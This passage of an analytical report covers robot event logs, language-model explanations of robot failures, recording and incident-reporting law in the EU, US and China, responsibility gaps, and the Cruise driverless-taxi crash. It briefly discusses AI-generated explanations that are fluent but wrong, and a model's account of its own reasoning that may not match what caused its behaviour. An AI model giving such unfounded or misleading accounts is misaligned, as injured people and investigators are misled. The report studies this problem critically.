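| Overview of the trip | Under 65% for one broad question in the hardest scenario, and about 75% or more for this type after the researchers reworded it |
| Changes of route | Consistently high |
| Whether the robot reached its goals | High in the two easier scenarios, with errors about failed goals in the hardest |
| Goals, positions and speeds | Over 50%, around 70% and over 75% in the three scenarios |
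| Steps in the decision program | Over 75%, but lower in the hardest scenario |

The researchers checked the rewording on the same recordings that had exposed the problem, so the improvement may not carry over to other trips.

The errors about failed goals would affect the answer to the nurse's question. In the hardest scenario, the model sometimes missed that a trip which began normally had ended in failure. The researchers suspect that the search step causes these errors, since many passages concern the same goal. If 40 passages describe the robot driving towards goal 1, one describes it giving up, and the search returns four, all four could come from the 40. The model might then summarise them accurately, and the nurse would read that the robot is still on its way.

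Seventeen volunteers also rated 48 of the answers, using a description of the robot's task and a map of each scenario. Three-quarters of those who gave their education had a master's degree or a doctorate, which made them an unusual audience. The volunteers rated whether each answer was understandable, satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful, but not whether it was true.

Most ratings were high. When an answer conflicted with the reference, the volunteers disagreed on how to rate it instead of consistently marking it down. One such answer, in the hardest scenario, contained nothing relevant to the question of whether the robot had completed its task.

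The researchers cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98 as a sign of "strong agreement" among the human ratings. This statistic measures whether the five ratings rise and fall together, not whether different people agree or whether the answers are correct. For *k* ratings it is

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the ratings' variances / variance of their total).

Suppose each volunteer gives an answer the same mark on all five questions. The variance of the total is then 25 times the variance of one rating, and the sum of the five ratings' variances is 5 times the variance of one rating, so α = 5/4 × (1 − 5/25) = 1. Alpha would still be 1 if the volunteers gave full marks to every false answer and the lowest marks to every true one.

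GPT-4's average scores followed a pattern similar to the volunteers'. But GPT-4 had the reference answers, which an injured person would not have.

### Newer models and camera pictures

Llama 2 is several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested nine newer models with 1,230 questions each about three ROS 2 systems, and they answered 98.22 per cent correctly on average. Those questions were about how a robot's programs fit together, which can be determined from the software itself. A log may not record the cause of an accident, in which case even a better model could not find it there.

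Models that explain robot failures from Robot Operating System (ROS) logs often fail to give consistently good answers, according to Scheltinga's *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. Scheltinga tried to improve them with further training.

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that narrates a real robot's experiences, and reports that it helped people recover the robot from failures more efficiently. Someone repairing a robot can test an explanation by trying the suggested fix, but the visitor has no such test for an explanation of her injury.

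The León group next used the robot's camera to supplement its text logs. Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Enhancing Robot Explanation Capabilities through Vision-Language Models* that text logs alone cannot conclusively identify an obstacle. When their new program detects a large increase in the length of the planned path, a *vision-language model*, which can describe images, writes a caption for the current camera picture and adds the caption to the log.

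The test consisted of one question about one simulated trip. The system was told to pay attention to the camera logs and asked what type of obstacle the robot had met. It answered that the picture showed a person's hand with blue and white stripes, and that this had probably caused the detour. The picture did show an arm in front of the robot.

The caption is useful, but it shows only what was in view when the path changed. The robot's planner did not use the caption to choose its route. If a faulty laser had caused the detour while someone was standing nearby, the system could have produced an equally fluent explanation that wrongly named that person as the cause.

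A wrong caption would also become part of the evidence. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-4 with vision correctly interpreted only half the robot videos. It mistook a picture of an empty box for a successful grasp. Newer models are likely to make fewer such mistakes, but once a caption is in the log, a hash chain protects it whether or not it is correct.

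The León software now uses newer models and captions a picture every five seconds, according to Ecosyste.ms' *explainable_ros*. A whole collision could happen between two captions, so investigators still need the pictures.

### Reasons recorded at the moment of decision

A model that explains a log afterwards has to guess which of the recorded facts mattered to the robot. The robot's software could instead store its reasons as it chooses each action. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a framework for this called TRACE, which adds to the record at four stages:

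1. For each object it detects, the robot stores which sensors contributed and how confident it is.
2. It links those detections to what it infers from them, such as "aisle blocked".
3. It stores the action it chose, the alternatives, the reason, and what would have changed the choice.
4. It compares the intended movement with the actual one.

In one simulated example, a robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away and records a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason. It also records that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2.

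Investigators can test a statement like this by giving the same software the same scene with the worker at 2.1 metres and seeing whether it slows the robot down. The record also predates the dispute, so nobody could have shaped it to suit one side. It takes up 70 to 175 megabytes an hour by Temel's estimate, far less than the León robot's camera pictures.

Temel tested TRACE on a simulated warehouse robot, not a physical one. The robot made 500 decisions in five scenarios. The main measure scores a decision as 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason, and 0 if any is missing. Temel reports a score of 98.1 per cent.

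That figure does not match the paper's count of 23 incomplete records, which would give 95.4 per cent. One scenario of 100 decisions scored 96.6 per cent, which is impossible if every decision counts as 0 or 1. Partial credit for incomplete records might explain both discrepancies, but the paper's definition does not allow it.

Temel also chose how often the simulated recorder would fail. It cut off the reason in 2 per cent of cases and ran out of time to work out what would have changed the choice in 2.5 per cent. If those failures are independent, the expected number of incomplete records is

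500 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.975) ≈ 22.

The count of 23 therefore mostly reflects the settings. The comparison with three established explanation methods is no stronger, because Temel estimated their scores without running them.

The measure also checks only whether a reason is present, so a robot that recorded "floor wet" for every decision could score 100 per cent. Temel acknowledges that the evaluation did not assess whether investigators would find the records useful.

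Temel's claims of legal compliance go further than the evidence. The paper states that TRACE satisfies the EU AI Act's logging requirement by producing "immutable" records, but the design includes no hashes, signatures or other protection against changes. Temel also offers no assessment by a regulator or certification body. TRACE may still help a maker meet legal duties.

Like a recorder that saves data only around triggers, TRACE could also lose the details needed to explain a collision that the robot never detected. After 24 hours, it keeps complete records only of the decisions it has flagged, and summaries of the rest.

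TRACE also needs software that exposes the objects it detects and the actions it considers. A learned model that turns pictures directly into movements may never produce a list of alternative actions. A developer could have a second model write a reason for each movement, but that reason would be a guess, however quickly the robot stored it.

The system in *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) has a similar weakness. One model captions the robot's camera image, and a language model gives a reason for the robot's actions. A heat map is meant to show which parts of the image influenced the caption, but a different image model produces it.

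Explanations given while a robot is moving can still help bystanders. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) generates them from camera images and the robot's predicted path. A person nearby can at least check the explanation against where the robot then goes.

### When a false explanation is convincing

The main objection to generated explanations is that they can be wrong but still fluent and persuasive. A non-expert who is put off by a raw log looks for help, but a clear explanation gives her no reason to, even when it is wrong. The León volunteers were divided in their response to wrong answers, which suggests that even educated readers can find a false explanation useful, though the study did not measure how many believed one.

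An explanation can also mislead by leaving out timing. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes an office robot, Alice, that invited a man to play a game. He declined, and Alice replied, "No worries, it's all good." But a language model was slow to produce the words, so Alice had already turned away from him before speaking, and the reply came across as sulking. A summary of the conversation would make the reply sound friendly, and only the time stamps of the speech and the turn would reveal the problem.

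Khalastchi warns that a model's account of its own reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour, and considers time stamps, commands and changes of state stronger evidence. This supports the usual response, which is to tie every statement in an explanation to log entries that someone else can check. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues similarly argue that basing answers on verified records reduces invented content.

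How much the reply explains depends on the statement. One example of an answer is "The robot gave up on its first goal because it could not find a path, since an obstacle blocked the door."

| Statement | Entry to check | What the entry establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gave up on the goal | Status 6 at 10:01:00 | The navigation software recorded that it had aborted the goal |
| It could not find a path | Two failures of the path-planning step | The planner failed twice, for an unknown reason |
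| An obstacle blocked the door | None | Nothing |

Requiring the model to cite a log entry for each statement would expose the third as a guess, which an answer without references would not do. But if the filter had written "possible obstacle" into the log, the model could cite that text, and the guess would look like a recorded fact. References should therefore lead to the original messages, not to the filter's sentences.

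The original messages also need protection. With the León group's adjustable method, every message about a goal's status enters the hash chain, but only one in ten messages from the decision program does. An outsider could therefore verify that the robot had abandoned a goal, but often couldn't verify the failures that explain why.

An explanation can cite genuine log entries and still be wrong because it leaves out an important one. For example, a remote operator might have closed the doorway on the robot's map a minute before the trip, and the search might not have returned that entry. The injured person's own expert should therefore have access to the whole log. The hospital should also keep the question, the retrieved passages, the model's version and every answer it gave, because otherwise one side could ask the same question several times and show the court only the answer it preferred.

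Even when a log is intact and an explanation cites it accurately, the explanation can be wrong about the cause. For example, it could correctly cite scans that an intruder had faked. A language model that only reads the log has no replays or outside evidence with which to detect the fakes.

A generated answer with references is probably good enough for a nurse who wants to know why a robot is late, since she can walk down the corridor and look. After an injury, it would be safer for investigators to determine the cause first and use the model only to put their findings into plain words, including any explanations they could not rule out. Researchers could test whether references protect non-experts by giving them true and false explanations, with and without links to the log, and comparing how many false ones they reject in each case.

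## What the law requires of makers and operators

The law partly determines whether the injured visitor's expert sees the delivery robot's log. It can require the maker to build a recorder into the robot, require the hospital to keep the data, and let a court order either of them to hand it over. The European Union has the most detailed rules for robots, but several of them had not taken effect by December 2026.

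| EU law | What it adds for robots | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Makers report flaws that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Injured people get access to evidence and help with proof | Products first sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Robots record software changes and safety decisions | 20 January 2027 |
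| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Makers supply security logs and updates | 11 December 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery | Makers log events and report serious incidents | By 2 August 2028 |

Van der Zwaan's *Technical perspective* also gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Older guides may say 14 January because the EU miscalculated several dates in the original text and corrected them in July 2023, as IBF Solutions explains.

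### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems. A robot's software can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws regulate and those laws require an independent body to assess the product before sale.

Amendments from July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), clarify what counts as a safety component. Software counts if its failure would endanger someone's health, but not if it serves only convenience or efficiency. The software a delivery robot uses to detect people would therefore count, though the program that assigns jobs to robots probably would not.

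Four articles of the Act deal with records and incidents. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies, it lists what the records must at least include, such as the start and end of each use and who checked a match. It has no such list for robots, so the maker has to decide which events are relevant.

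Under Articles 19 and 26, the maker and the operator must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The storage needed depends almost entirely on what the maker chose to log. If the León robot ran around the clock, six months of logs would take up about 260 gigabytes if they covered only speed commands, decisions and other small topics, and about 435 terabytes if they covered everything. For a fleet of 100,000 robots that log only their decisions, Temel estimates more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) before compression.

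Article 26 also requires an operator that identifies a serious incident to tell the maker immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health or property. Article 73 requires the maker to report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The report is due as soon as the maker finds a likely link between the AI system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after the maker or operator learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

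To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires the maker to inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later work on the cause. A maker could break this rule by installing new software on the robot after a collision and erasing the version that was running.

### How the 2026 amendments changed the rules for machinery

None of these four articles will apply directly to a robot whose software is high-risk because of machinery law. Legislators wanted to avoid overlapping requirements, so the July 2026 amendments moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of laws for which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, mainly those on classification and testing. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that in principle a maker will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

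Makers will face similar duties under the Machinery Regulation. The amendments require the European Commission to add AI requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. These requirements must reflect Articles 19 and 73 of the AI Act and the part of the Act that contains Article 12. The AI Act's own rules for other regulated products, such as medical devices, start on the same day, a year later than planned.

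Article 26 is not among the articles that the Commission must carry over. The Machinery Regulation mostly binds companies that make and sell machines, and the Commission will add to the regulation's requirements for the machines themselves. Such an addition probably could not oblige a hospital to keep logs for six months or to tell anyone about an injury. Unless another law fills the gap, the EU will require the maker to report a serious incident without requiring the hospital to tell the maker about it.

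The number of robots affected is also uncertain. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this wording includes a people detector that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. If the wording excludes the detector, the detector is not high-risk, and the new AI requirements will not cover it.

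### Records of interventions and safety software

The Machinery Regulation has its own record-keeping requirements, which apply to new machines from 20 January 2027, whether or not their software is high-risk. A robot must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not, and of any change to its settings.

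A log of interventions, and of each version of the safety software uploaded after sale, must remain available for five years after the upload. Machines with some autonomy must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year.

These periods are better suited to investigating takeovers than the AI Act's six months. If an intruder plants a program that causes an injury a year later, the record of the change should still exist. But an attack that uses a stolen password or a misleading poster changes no software, so this log might contain nothing unusual. The regulation also does not require anyone outside the company to hold a hash of the log.

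Makers still need to know how detailed the evidence must be. The draft European standard prEN 50742, from March 2026, covers tracing logs and evidence collection, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

The regulation gives the injured visitor no right to see either record. Both serve "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the safety requirements, when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A maker could cite the word "exclusively" to resist handing the log to a court. The visitor's lawyer could reply that the word limits only the purpose for which the maker must create the log, so a judge could still order its disclosure. Courts have not yet been able to settle this because the rule does not yet apply.

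### Reporting flaws that attackers exploit

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to another device or a network, including robots. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must notify a national computer-security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform. The duty also covers flaws in robots that customers bought years ago.

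Suppose an intruder drives a hospital's delivery robot into someone on a Friday, and the maker first gets reliable evidence of the exploited flaw at 9 a.m. the following Wednesday. The maker must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Thursday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Saturday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users, in this case the hospital.

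The deadlines start only when the maker learns of the attack. Investigators may need weeks to tell a takeover from a malfunction, so the first warning could come long after the injury.

A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the owner's permission. The 2024 attacks in which intruders shouted through Ecovacs vacuums would have met this definition. Laflamme's work on the G1 and tokay0's on the Shark vacuums would not, because both were researchers testing machines they had legitimate access to. A maker that knows strangers could take over its robots can therefore go months without having to report it under this rule.

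From 11 December 2027, makers of new products will also have to fix flaws for a stated support period, normally at least five years. The products must record relevant security activity, such as access to data and changes to functions. Users must be able to opt out of this recording, so an operator might switch off a log that would have shown an intruder's access.

### Evidence and proof in court

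The Product Liability Directive makes the maker of a defective product pay for injuries without proof that the maker was careless. The new version covers software as well as hardware and applies to products first sold after 9 December 2026. Each EU country must write it into its own law.

An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Few visitors could do this with a robot, so the directive helps them obtain evidence. If a visitor presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. A maker might have to supply the filtered sentences described in the previous section as well as the raw log.

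The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations, although the maker can try to disprove it:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

A missing log may therefore count against a maker that had the data and withheld it. The presumption is less certain to apply if the robot overwrote the data before anyone asked for it, since a company cannot disclose what it no longer has. But if the Machinery Regulation required the robot to keep that data, the missing log might itself breach a safety rule. The visitor would have to persuade the court that the rule exists to prevent collisions, not just to help inspectors.

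If the case is still too technically complex for her after disclosure, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. In the earlier example of a robot with a slow reaction and worn brakes, she could establish that the software was slow without reconstructing every message.

If a missing login check made the robot defective, the maker owes the injured person full compensation, even though an intruder sent the command that caused the harm. The maker may try to recover money from the intruder afterwards.

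The directive covers makers, importers and some sellers, but not operators such as the hospital. To hold the hospital liable for poor maintenance, the visitor would usually have to prove fault under national law. The Commission proposed similar help with evidence for fault claims involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Most robots now in use were sold before 9 December 2026. Anyone they injure will have to rely on the 1985 directive, which has no rule on disclosure and leaves the burden of proof on the injured person.

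### China's identity codes for humanoids

China has started by identifying its humanoid robots. In May 2026 a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character code. Two characters stand for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot, according to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

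By early June the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). This was well short of the whole industry, since China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

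Anyone can scan a coded robot with a phone to see its maker, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). The scheme also tracks what happens to the robot later. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有"身份证"* (2026) explains that sellers and users must register robots in a product database. Repairers need authorisation to replace a key part, and must relink the code and retest the robot.

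It is less clear whether the scheme records how the robot behaves. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the scheme logs joint wear, battery status and AI training history, but the accounts from Xinhua, Guangming Daily and Beijing Daily do not mention these. No account describes a record of accidents or of the commands that preceded them.

The committee's chair, Xie Shaofeng, told Xinhua that the industry needs the scheme because, after an accident, it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defect without a real-time, trustworthy chain of data. The code solves the smaller problem of identifying the robot. It could confirm, for example, whether the robot that kicked the boy in Urumqi was a G1. But in Xiangyang, nobody disputed which robot had kicked the girl, and her family wanted to know how the company had trained the person controlling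 it.

Guangming Daily reports that only *group standards* exist for the code so far, and that mandatory ones are still in preparation. Industry bodies issue group standards, and companies choose whether to adopt them. Xinhua's English report describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access". That rule therefore binds companies that have joined the scheme, but it is not yet a legal ban on selling robots without a code.

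Identity codes may soon extend to every kind of robot under draft rules that the ministry published on 6 November 2026, with comments open until 5 December, according to the technology site IT之家 (2026). The draft relies on a voluntary national standard for the code. That standard would become binding in practice once the rules refer to it.

On 2 December the ministry also proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, along with eight other mandatory standards covering areas such as electrical and mechanical safety, IT之家 reported. The ethics standard would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators. It would also require time limits for deleting data and the permanent erasure of all data when a robot is scrapped. These privacy rules could cause evidence to be destroyed unless the final text exempts robots involved in accidents.

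Six voluntary national standards for humanoids take effect earlier, on 1 April 2027. One recommends a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's Chinese-language report (2026). The report describes this as a walking speed, so the limit would not have slowed the foot that hit the girl in Xiangyang. The standards also require a humanoid to update its measurements of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. These measurements would help an investigator, but the report mentions no requirement to store them.

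### American workplace and product law

The United States has no general federal law that requires robots to carry an event recorder. Driverless cars have their own crash-reporting rules. For other robots, the duties depend mainly on whether the injured person was at work and whether the robot is a consumer product.

OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It applies general rules, such as those on guarding machines and locking off their power, and requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an injury that leads to hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. Most employers with more than 10 employees must also record, within seven days, any work injury that needs more than first aid, and keep the record for five years.

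These records describe the injury but not the robot's behaviour, and they cover only workers. If a delivery robot knocks down a nurse and a visitor, and both spend the night in hospital, the hospital must report the nurse's injury to OSHA but not the visitor's. State rules on hospital accidents may require more.

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, importers, distributors and retailers of consumer products to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the information is unclear, a company can normally take up to 10 working days to investigate before reporting. The public may never see the report, because the law restricts what the commission can publish about a named company.

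An injured person can get the robot's log by suing. In federal court, each side can ask the other for relevant electronic records, and the other normally has 30 days to respond. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve these records. If it loses a log through carelessness, the judge can order measures to make up for the loss. But the judge can tell the jury to assume the log was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Under the new EU directive, a claimant does not have to prove such intent when a maker withholds evidence.

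### The rules applied to three robots

The table lists the duties that matter most when a robot injures someone or an attacker takes control of it. It includes EU rules that begin in 2027 but not the AI requirements due in 2028, which the Commission has not yet written.

| Robot and place | Who must record | Who must report, to whom and how fast | Who can obtain the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, EU | Maker builds software and safety logs into new robots from 20 January 2027 | Maker reports exploited flaws to the national security team and ENISA in 24 hours | Safety authorities, the hospital, courts |
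| Delivery robot, US | Hospital records staff injuries in seven days | Hospital reports staff deaths to OSHA in eight hours and severe injuries in 24 | OSHA, both sides in a lawsuit |
| Hired humanoid, EU | Same as the delivery robot | Same as the delivery robot | Safety authorities, the owner or hirer, courts |
| Hired humanoid, US | Employer records injuries to its own staff in seven days | Employer reports to OSHA as above; maker or seller reports dangerous defects to the CPSC in 24 hours if it is a consumer product | OSHA or CPSC, both sides in a lawsuit |
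| Hired humanoid, China | Maker and repairer record identity, registration and repairs if they have joined the scheme | The identity scheme has no injury report | Anyone can scan the identity; a court may order other evidence |
| Home vacuum, EU | Maker builds a security log into new models from 11 December 2027 | Maker reports exploited flaws as above, and serious accidents to the national authority without undue delay | The owner, safety authorities, courts |
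| Home vacuum, US | No one | Maker, importer or retailer reports dangerous defects to the CPSC in 24 hours | CPSC, both sides in a lawsuit |

The hospital and the hirer appear in the EU rows because of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It lets the user of a connected product request the data the product generates, even if only the maker can access it. The user can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent investigator. The visitor is not a user, so she cannot request the delivery robot's data under the Act. Data protection law lets her request her personal data, which could include pictures of her but probably not the robot's speed commands.

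If a hospital's delivery robot breaks a visitor's wrist, the law requires little of the hospital as operator. In the EU, employers must keep a list of accidents that put workers off work for more than three days, but this does not cover visitors. The robot's maker must alert the authorities if it finds that the robot is dangerous, but it may not hear of the injury, and one collision may not convince it that the robot is at fault. The hospital could close this gap in its purchase contract by requiring both sides to preserve the robot's log and exchange information within a day.

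Besides its maker, a hired humanoid may involve a rental firm that owns it, a mall that hires it, and a third company that employs its remote operator. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will require the maker to build in the logs, but it does not specify which of the other companies must copy them before the robot's next booking. In the United States, a spectator's injury may not reach any federal agency if the robot is a professional machine. If the maker also sells the same model to households, the CPSC is more likely to treat it as a consumer product.

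**Home vacuum** makers face stricter rules on reporting than on record-keeping. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances, so a vacuum does not need the five-year software log or the one-year safety log. Its mapping software is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act because it mostly serves convenience. But the maker must report serious accidents under the EU's general product-safety law and exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act. This balance is reasonable for such a light machine, except that an owner who suspects a takeover before 2028 may find no security log to check.

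### Whether learning machines leave no one responsible

Many of these laws make a company pay for harm it did not foresee. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that holding people responsible in this way becomes unjust when machines learn. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to influence it.

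The programmer of a learned model has no written rules to read and correct. If the machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on experiences the programmer never saw. Matthias concluded that neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for everything it does. Since society is unlikely to give up learning machines, he expected that nobody could justly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

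The accident in Xiangyang left no such gap. An employee was controlling the robot, and children were standing within reach of its leg. Suppose instead that the robot had been adjusting its own spin through practice, and its foot now reached 20 centimetres further than before. Even if nobody could have predicted the extra reach, the organisers knew that a kicking robot can hit people close to it, and they could have put a cordon well beyond the leg's full reach.

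Someone can therefore be responsible for the injury even if nobody predicted the exact movement. Makers may also have had warnings. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the American company Figure AI, alleged that its humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. A lawsuit is not proof, but if a maker's own engineer had measured such forces, the maker could hardly call a serious head injury unforeseeable. Matthias's argument is stronger when the kind of harm is new, not just the movement that causes it.

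The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, people will wrongly blame the human nearest to it, who may have had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers, because the blame they absorb protects the reputations of the company and its technology. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators worked with misleading instruments, and the crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

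The museum's decision to blame the employee in Xiangyang partly fits this pattern. Unlike the people in Elish's examples, the employee had direct control of the robot and could have waited until the children moved, so some of the blame seems fair. But others decided how much training to provide, whether to put up a cordon and whether to let a kindergarten class stand beside a robot still in rehearsal.

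An event recorder could make this problem worse. It would record to a fraction of a second when the employee pressed the control, but it would not record the training or the missing cordon. Investigators who relied on the robot's data would have strong evidence against the employee and none against the managers. The recording duties in EU machinery law have the same limitation, because they concern the machine. To judge the managers, investigators need staff rotas, training records and the contract between the museum and the exhibition company.

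A common reply to Matthias is that laws can set in advance who pays for harm. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the arrangements people make, not on how complex the machine is. China's Civil Code already contains such arrangements. An employer is liable for harm that its employees cause in their work, the manager of a public place is liable for failing to take reasonable safety precautions, and a maker is liable for a defective product. The girl's family would not need to show that anyone had predicted the kick. The employer rule also shifts the cost from the employee to the company, which partly addresses Elish's concern.

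Matthias could object that this only shifts the injustice to the company, which may have to pay for something it could not control. Supporters of strict liability reply that payment need not imply blame, and that the company profits from the robot, can insure against accidents and is better placed than a five-year-old to prevent them. This is a convincing argument for compensation but a weaker one for punishing a particular engineer, which should still require proof that the engineer did something wrong.

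Even where liability rules apply, an injured person may be unable to collect compensation or prove a claim. Humanoids are now so cheap that the company hiring one out may be too small to pay for a serious injury unless it has insurance. If the robot correctly followed its operator's remote commands, an injured child's family may also find it hard to show that the robot was defective. They could argue that a robot sold for public shows should stop its leg when a child is in the way, but the court would have to decide whether buyers and bystanders were entitled to expect that.

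Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate blame for past harm from the duty to explain a decision and the duty to prevent further harm. Even full compensation fulfils neither duty. The published reports on Xiangyang do not say whether the girl's family received the training records it had asked for in the settlement.

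## What driverless-car investigations have shown

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have less room to withhold information after an injury than the exhibition company in Xiangyang had. They usually need state permits, a federal order requires them to report crashes, and outside investigators can examine what happened. These arrangements have applied in several serious cases, including one in which the company left out the most important fact.

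### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the car's data and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what employees had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to a California regulator. Exponent timed the events from the moment the taxi hit the woman.

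| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 kilometres an hour |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops, then starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds makes the software order an immediate stop |
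| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, about 6 metres beyond its first stop |

The taxi's software had tracked the woman correctly for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It predicted her path and the Nissan's but did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her only if it had braked by the time she landed, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. A human driver typically needs more than a second to react, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

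Exponent's timings suggest that the taxi would have stopped in time if it had braked on detecting that the Nissan had hit her. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking, which is a long time for a computer. But Exponent also wrote that the taxi's collision with her might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first one.

The dragging had a different cause. The software had lost track of the woman's position and misclassified the impact as a side collision. After a side collision, the taxi was designed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. On this account, correcting either the misclassification or the map error would have prevented the dragging.

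Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A camera on the taxi's left side showed the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but never identified them as part of a person. Investigators could therefore determine from the recording what happened and why, although Cruise removed confidential passages from the published analysis, including details of how the collision detector worked.

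### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a group chat that the taxi had moved again after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. According to the Quinn Emanuel report in Cruise's filing, the company planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions about it, but not to mention the dragging unless an official asked.

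Early news stories had wrongly blamed the taxi for the whole accident. Senior staff concentrated on correcting those stories, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". Their briefings therefore emphasised the Nissan's role.

Cruise employees gave their first federal briefing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. The video failed around the point of impact, and the employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later, Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the form asked for details from before, during and after the crash.

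In a second report, due after ten days, Cruise said there were no updates. A paralegal filed it without a lawyer's review. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for a fuller account.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. The company's analysts examined the presenter's computer and confirmed that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not determine which video he had played.

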